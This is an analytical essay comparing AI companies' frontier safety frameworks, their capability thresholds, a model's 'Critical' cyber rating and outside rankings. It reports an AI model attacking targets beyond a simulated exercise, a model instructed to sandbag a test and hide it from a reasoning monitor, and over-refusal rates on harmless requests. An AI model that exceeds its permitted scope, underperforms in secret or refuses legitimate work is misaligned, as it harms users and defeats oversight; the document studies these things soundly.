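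Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), company experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release may continue. They also propose changes to the policy, so the people who judge whether a model has reached a threshold can suggest moving it. Any change needs the approval of the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission.

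Several others at Anthropic can object to a release but usually cannot stop it. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. The Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who may publish their criticisms. Outside review is required if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The board and the Trust can veto a release only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's models with its competitors'.

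Google leaves some decisions to "the appropriate governance function". ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, describes an internal body that must approve a written safety case before a broad release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of the latest version, calls its new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

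Canadian departments also assess their own software, but they have to ask ministers to approve anything at the top risk level. Under these three frameworks, no decision goes to anyone beyond the company's officers, directors and trustees.

### Three capabilities in three frameworks

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them. Higher threshold: replaces a world-leading specialist in developing new ones | A critical level and a lower "tracked" level, both of which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons |
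| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | None | A critical level |
| Automated AI research | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates research | Replaces the entire research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Critical levels |

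OpenAI and Anthropic set similar lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but the same model could cross one and not the other. Both thresholds require that the model give real help to people with basic technical training. OpenAI's covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's covers making or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it. If a model helped people make a weapon but not deploy it, an assessor could find that it had crossed only OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI also measures the help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives a baseline only for its higher threshold, where it suggests comparing against a world with the best AI models of 2023.

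The companies differ much more in what they would do next. A model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the higher threshold at Anthropic and very probably at OpenAI. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat. If the model reached Google's critical level, Google would let development continue as long as it judged the model secure enough against theft, and would require further safeguards only before releasing it outside the company.

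OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattack capability, the higher of which is called Critical. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in its upcoming model Astra. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no cyberattack threshold. Before 2026, the policy listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and Anthropic removed that listing in February 2026 without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the company may think such attacks are unlikely to be catastrophic.

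The two companies' definitions of harm fit that explanation. A cyberattack could plausibly kill nobody but cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is enough to count as severe for OpenAI. Anthropic's policy is about risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which sounds like a higher bar. So a model that could break into well-defended banks and power grids might halt development at OpenAI without crossing any threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic may still have safeguards against hacking, because it deals with other risks outside this policy, but the policy doesn't commit the company to act at any particular level of hacking ability.

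Google has a critical level for large-scale manipulation, which Anthropic and OpenAI lack. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list in February 2026, and OpenAI treats them as a research subject, with no formal threshold for them.

Automated AI research is on all three lists because it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner than anyone has prepared for. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year might bring three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Five times the pace would give a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold,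 in a year.

If the two baselines were the same, a company whose AI had tripled the pace of progress would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's Critical level. It would probably have reached OpenAI's High level, which requires stronger security but not a halt.

### Anthropic drops an implied promise to pause

Anthropic's response to a crossed threshold used to look much more like OpenAI's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied Anthropic would pause whenever its safeguards were insufficient.

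Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed that language. Anthropic now promises to keep the protections it already has, whatever its competitors do. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will argue for these but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

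Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The second reason, which Williams and Freund also report, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

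The old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any case where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had still been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the piece on the forum LessWrong recalled employees encouraging that impression by describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

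Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. A pause by Anthropic would have been a believable warning because it would have been costly, and they doubt that a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release would alarm anyone as much. They worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken them without publishing more in return. They also argue that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if collective action is the real problem, and that it could have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as requiring board approval for models above a certain capability level.

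They became more favourable on closer reading, mainly because Anthropic would now publish a list of safety goals and Risk Reports that cover even some models it uses only internally. They also noted that no existing safeguard had been lowered. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. If Anthropic was not going to pause, keeping the promise would eventually have meant using the escape clause, and the company would have been tempted to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that a company openly admit its constraints.

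Their case for dropping the promise depends on a pause being unrealistic, which is now less certain. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Competition evidently does not rule out every pause. But Anthropic chose the timing and terms of this one, and it may not have accepted a pause that an old rule forced on it at a worse moment.

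### When competitors set the tolerance

Companies bring the collective action problem into their own rules when they set limits on marginal risk. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and together the models create a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack. If either company withdrew its model, an attacker would switch to the other and the chance would still be 1%, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero. Both can therefore meet any limit on marginal risk, however strict, while the chance of an attack stays at 1% per year.

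When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well they are protected. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept less security than it recommends if competitors protect comparable models no better.

OpenAI can adjust its safeguards in response to competitors too. AINews reports that it must still keep them more protective than the industry norm, but this minimum would fall if the norm fell.

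Anthropic makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry as a whole poses a high risk, it must discuss that openly, compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must also both approve in that situation. These requirements are useful, but none limits how much risk the argument can justify.

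Comparisons with competitors can also lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is ahead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It has promised the same if all its close competitors can make that case and it has not matched their protection. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is better than its own and costs about the same.

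All of this depends on evidence about other companies' unreleased models and internal security, which those companies have strong reasons to keep secret. The default therefore matters a great deal, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic changed its default in February. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could relax them if competitors were laxer. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the lenient rule now applies instead of the strict one.

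### A research threshold that moved as models approached it

The February rewrite also replaced a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to rule out. The company has since revised the new one twice.

| Version | In force from | What counts as reaching the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A second, higher threshold covers dramatic acceleration |
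| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same, with "progress" defined as progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Replacing the entire research staff at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The models had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based the verdict in its February risk report mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

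Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and kept a version of the higher one, so a model that could replace a junior researcher no longer triggered any requirements. Anthropic had also promised to make a detailed case, once a model reached the entry-level threshold, that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Version 3.0 turned that promise into a recommendation to the industry, although Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models.

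The July revision addressed a subtler case, in which AI might make research much faster than it would otherwise be while the overall pace stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the threshold was meant to detect the start of a process in which AI builds better AI ever faster. The distinction is sensible, but it means that AI could be responsible for most of the continuing progress without reaching the threshold. The company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

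A week later, Anthropic may already have crossed it. The company's August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards "not crossed".

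The difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly smaller than the error in the estimate. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the project, read the public version of the assessment and judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. AP (2026) reported METR's finding as development running about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. For the threshold to be crossed, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

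Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. It based the decision on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because one judgment is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast also makes sense, since measured progress lags behind the research that produced it. But Anthropic did not let METR publish some material, including the forecasts, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

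Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The February and July revisions look a lot like this, even if Anthropic made each of them for good reasons. November's declaration better fits Anthropic's own theory that a company will more readily admit crossing a threshold when the admission is less burdensome. Anthropic may also have been more forthcoming because the declaration was in a prospectus, where US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

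The admission did have milder consequences. Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development that AI systems check for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of its models' goals, and Risk Reports that outsiders review. It had already finished one part of this work in October, an automated method for finding ways round its own filters, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Reaching the threshold would require a halt only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that it was well ahead, or that its competitors were better protected.

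### What the law adds

Lawmakers have mostly built on these frameworks and left the thresholds to the companies. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers of models with systemic risk a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company defines its own tiers of risk, largely by capability, and explains when it would consider a risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. The Code does not specify how wide the margin should be or how much risk is too much.

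Anthropic's experience suggests that the margin will be hard to set. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling between rounds of tests. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It then dropped the number, explaining that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed.

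California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it. Among other criteria, the risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires a published framework and defines the harm it covers in casualties and dollars. California's threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. An attack that killed 300 people would be large enough to count as catastrophic in California but would fall short of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires thousands of casualties.

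The companies have dealt with the mismatch by writing second documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The thresholds that people debate most in public may therefore not be the ones a court would enforce.

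California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish a framework, breaks its own rules or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not let the state declare a threshold too high or override a company's honest finding that a model is below it. A company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic could probably have made its February changes without breaking this law.

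Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can therefore keep a model off the EU market even if the developer considers the risk acceptable. But because there is no official risk limit, the Commission must show either that the company misapplied its own criteria or that those criteria were inadequate.

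These powers are also weakest over models used inside the company, where automated AI research is most likely to matter. A company can use a model to speed up its own research for months without selling it, and it is unclear how far the EU's rules apply to a model that never enters the European market. California requires companies to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, but this requirement does not give the state the power to stop the work.

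## How test results became a "Critical" rating for one model

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack capability stayed hypothetical until August 2026, when the company was testing an unreleased model called Astra. After a few days of tests, staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out Astra having reached that level, and OpenAI announced this the next day. On 1 September the company said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Two days later it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra.

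### Two ways to be Critical

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both concern exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a software flaw, and hardened systems, which have extra protections against attack. In shortened form, with the words that need judgement in italics, the conditions are:

1. Without human help, the model can find unknown flaws *of all severity levels* in *many hardened critical systems* and build working exploits for them.
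2. Given only a broad goal, the model can plan a *novel* attack on *hardened* targets and carry it out *end to end*.

The framework defines none of these words. "Many" could mean five or five hundred. An up-to-date phone is hardened compared with an old office printer, but perhaps not compared with a military network. "Critical systems" might mean only power grids and banks, or also the browsers and operating systems their staff use. Even severity is uncertain, because security professionals often rate the same flaw differently when they score it again months later.

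OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement of 1 September, says Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across "many well-protected systems". That description resembles the first condition but is easier to satisfy because it leaves out "critical" and "all severity levels". The announcement quotes both conditions without specifying which one Astra met.

### What each test supports

Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. It includes results from Irregular, an outside security company that also published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

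| Test | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in one browser component | 100% | Building exploits (condition 1) | Finding unknown flaws |
| Newer internal test: 20 recent flaws in the same component | Far above the previous model; used two unknown flaws | Building exploits and, to some extent, finding flaws (condition 1) | Other software |
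| Expert-led test on a browser | Working exploit for the official release | Unaided work on a hardened target (both conditions) | "Many" |
| Expert-led test on an operating system | Working exploit | Unaided work on a hardened target (both conditions) | "Many" |
| Irregular: 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 solved | "Many" (condition 1) | "Hardened" |
| Irregular: 10 long attack scenarios | 9 solved at least once | "End to end" (condition 2) | "Hardened" |

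The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. ExploitBench gives the model known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code, along with a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks for that flaw if any attempt succeeds. A model whose attempts were independent and succeeded 60% of the time would still have about a two in three chance of scoring 100%.

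Astra may also have learned about some of these flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that. OpenAI therefore built the newer test from V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the newer test and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. Sol had scored 78.5% on the older test, ExploitBench. Memory may explain part of the drop for both models, but the newer test may also be harder or marked more strictly. It separates the models more clearly, with Astra scoring 3.4 times as much as Sol, compared with 1.3 times on ExploitBench. The two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during testing are more relevant to the first condition than either score. All 61 flaws in the two tests were in V8, so the scores are weak evidence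 of how Astra would do against other software.

The expert-led tests come closest to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system by finding unreported flaws. They gave it the source code and standard research tools and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to contribute ideas.

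Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The specialists working for OpenAI then discovered that they had misjudged how hardened their target was, because the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In less than 12 hours, Astra also produced an exploit for the operating system that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

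### Whether two targets make "many"

Two successes out of two don't establish a high success rate. A model able to break into only half of all such targets would succeed at both about a quarter of the time. But the threshold requires "many" rather than "most", so breaking into half of a few hundred hardened products would meet it. The rating also depends on whether the assessor counts products or machines. One browser can run on a very large number of machines, so a single exploit could be enough for "many" machines, even though the two successes cover only two products.

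Other tests in the system card cover more targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. OpenAI also tested both models on 22 programs similar to some in its own systems, nearly all with flaws that were not yet public. Astra broke into ten and Sol into one.

These results are good evidence for "many" but weaker evidence for "hardened". OpenAI relies on further layers of protection around programs like the 22 it tested. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The evidence for "many" comes mainly from less protected targets, while most of the evidence about hardened targets comes from two products.

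Irregular and OpenAI may also mean different things by "hardened". A browser with all its normal protections switched on might count as hardened for OpenAI but not as "fully hardened" for Irregular. Or OpenAI may have given the model more time and computing power.

The phrase "critical systems" has even less support. OpenAI's disaster scenarios include attacks on industrial control systems and the international financial system, but the system card describes no successful test attack on either.

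The case for the second condition is stronger, because it requires neither "many" nor "critical systems". The framework treats attacks that use newly discovered flaws as novel, and Astra started the expert-led tests with little more than a goal. The evidence is weakest on "end to end", because taking over one computer is usually only a step in a larger attack. Irregular's ten scenarios test longer operations, and Astra's average success rate on them was 59%, 32 percentage points above Sol's. Together, the evidence makes the Critical rating reasonable, though a stricter assessor could have kept Astra at High based on the same results.

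OpenAI could have left less room for argument by treating its cyber tests as it treated its biology tests. For each of its four current tests of Critical biological capability, it chose a score with advice from experts and published it as a sign that a model might have reached that level. Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical for biology. The system card gives no such scores for the cyber tests. The framework allows "holistic judgment", which is sensible when a benchmark is contaminated but prevents outsiders from working out which results would have kept Astra at High.

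### Who judged the model and its safeguards

OpenAI's announcements use "we" and do not identify who decided that Astra was Critical. The framework assigns that finding to the Safety Advisory Group. According to the system card, the group made a recommendation about the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership determined that they were sufficient for a public launch. Irregular contributed evidence about capability, and four private companies tried to defeat the safeguards, but the framework gives outsiders no vote.

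OpenAI also had commercial reasons to welcome the rating. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considers sales of AI for cyberdefence a crucial source of revenue. Calling a model Critical warns the public, but it also advertises to security teams that the model is extremely good at finding flaws. The company could earn that revenue only if it also judged the safeguards good enough to release the model.

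The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it, up from 59% for Sol, and further filters check what gets past the model. None of the four private companies found a bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But Astra could do damage on its own initiative. When the UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult security exercises in a simulation, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra sometimes identified the environment as a simulation, so it might behave differently in real systems.

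The framework's standard for safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it gives no number for that either. Someone could therefore have accepted every measurement in the system card and still refused the release.

### What OpenAI paused and restarted

A "Critical" rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release, but it is not a ban. OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards, and it is hard to say whether it kept that promise. On 7 August it announced stricter security controls and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them, which could count as specifying the safeguards and then enforcing them.

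But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcements describe many individual protections but no general standard for Critical models that an outsider could check them against.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
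| After a security incident in July | Paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security controls |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run and many research tasks on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
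| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause followed a cybersecurity test in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was not a response to the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both this incident and the early findings about Astra as reasons for the wider slowdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the threshold caused.

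The large run was meant to train future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it four days before announcing that the current version was Critical, so the highest rating in the framework did not stop work on a successor. OpenAI says new safety and security requirements were in place by then.

The rating affected what customers could do. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, in Campus Technology, reports that the public version of Astra reviews code for security problems and fixes them, but refuses requests such as writing a sample exploit. OpenAI gave the more advanced functions to a small group of testers first, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

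### Acting on "cannot rule out"

In August, OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). AI companies had made similar decisions about biological weapons the year before. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold that required them, but it added them because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer, a High rating for biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

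OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating for Astra's cyber capability, but fourteen months after the ChatGPT agent decision, the Astra system card still described the High biology rating as precautionary. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers can run an exploit in a laboratory to see whether it works, but cannot safely let a novice try to build a biological weapon, so they have to rely on substitutes such as questions about laboratory work.

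"Cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof, so anyone who wants to do without extra safeguards has to show that a model is not dangerous. That is hard to prove, because OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do with better prompts or tools.

A scoring rule in the biology tests works the same way. Astra answered 63% of one set of 60 questions correctly, below the 80% that suggests High capability. It refused or only partly answered some others, and OpenAI counted those as correct in case the model was withholding knowledge, which raised the score to 90%. Astra passed three of the four tests for High biological capability under this rule, but would have passed only two without it.

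Low scores are even less reassuring if models can underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide the fact. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, this result is not evidence that it would underperform unprompted.

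Nobody can rule out anything completely, so the phrase must mean that the probability is above some threshold. OpenAI's announcement did not give that threshold, but a rough calculation suggests that it could reasonably be quite low. Suppose that releasing a Critical model without special safeguards has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, and that a delay costing $1 billion would prevent that loss. The delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 10%. A company would be right to delay models just above that level, even though nearly nine in ten of them would turn out not to be Critical.

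OpenAI now applies the same burden of proof to individual tasks inside the company. When the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Astra's limits also burden customers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1% for Sol, while its refusals of requests that SecureBio wanted blocked rose from 66.2% to 82.9%. In cybersecurity, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for sample exploits without Daybreak Blue, and 92% with it. Defenders use sample exploits to find out which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would hinder some legitimate security work,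 according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. If attackers have other tools, delaying defenders' work is itself a security risk, and the $1 billion in the calculation would have to include the damage from flaws that defenders fixed too late.

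## What outside reviewers find when they check the companies

OpenAI gave no outsider a vote on whether to release Astra, but outsiders do check the companies' work. They may grade a company's written framework, test what its models can do, or judge whether its estimate of the remaining risk is right. A company can do well on one check and badly on another. A detailed framework doesn't make a model safe, and testing a model's hacking ability doesn't show whether the company has that model under control.

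### Grading the written frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers wrote it for SaferAI, a nonprofit focused on AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

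Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can earn 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. Wording such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher gave the first scores in three of the four areas, and a second gave them in governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until "disagreements were minimal".

This should make the scores consistent across companies, but we can't tell from it how reliable they are. The reviewers checked scores a colleague had already given, much like the compliance experts who saw GPT-4's label before choosing their own. There is no second set of independent scores, so nobody can calculate a kappa. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable graders could disagree about whether a company has addressed something "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so another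 team could grade the same documents and compare.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and this finding probably doesn't depend on such fine distinctions. A description in words, such as a scenario the company would not accept, could have earned some credit, but the frameworks mostly used terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check.

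The low totals are harder to interpret because SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score only 54%. But that is three times the median score, so most companies could score much higher by adopting their competitors' commitments.

A high score also wouldn't prove that a framework is good. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was wise, so a company could set its capability thresholds far too high and still score well. A company may also fail to do what it promised in writing. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. The draft of xAI's framework had included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattack, and the final framework,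 published a month later, contained no such thresholds.

Scores go out of date too. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer implied a promise to pause.

SaferAI had also helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, to write one of the frameworks it graded. G42 came third with 24%. The study discloses SaferAI's involvement, and nothing in it suggests that the graders were lenient. But they took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the study, and a company that follows SaferAI's advice is likely to do well by SaferAI's criteria. G42's best area was governance, where its 38% was second only to Anthropic's 49%. Without governance, G42 would have come fifth. SaferAI could have dealt with the conflict fairly easily by asking somebody else to grade G42's framework.

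### Why rankings of Meta and Google disagree

Two other groups rank AI companies on safety. AI Lab Watch gives each company an overall percentage, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators in six areas. Both place Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI rates Meta slightly higher.

| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
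| SaferAI: risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| SaferAI: risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| SaferAI: risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| SaferAI: risk governance | 15% | 12% |
| **SaferAI: overall** | 21% | 20% |
| **AI Lab Watch: overall** | 5% | 20% |

Most of this disagreement arises because the rankings measure different things. SaferAI assessed only the frameworks. Meta's includes concrete threat scenarios and detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google's often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two rankings also count work such as safety research and model cards, for which SaferAI gave Google no credit. The percentages come from different scales, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. Still, small differences in grading probably don't explain why Meta is level with Google in one ranking and has a quarter of Google's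 score in another.

Meta's lead over Google in the SaferAI ranking is so small that the two are better described as tied. The ranking weights four areas equally, which gives Meta an average of 21.25% and Google 20.5%. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the other three areas for 20% each, Google would lead by about the same margin.

SaferAI's own first edition, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. SaferAI later narrowed the scope, partly because large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. That is reasonable, but so is including everything, since a company's research and test reports are evidence of what it does. We therefore can't learn much from these rankings about how reliably people grade companies. To learn that, two groups would have to grade the same documents on the same criteria without seeing each other's scores.

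### Testing Astra on a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, no model had yet beaten even its small, weakly defended range. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

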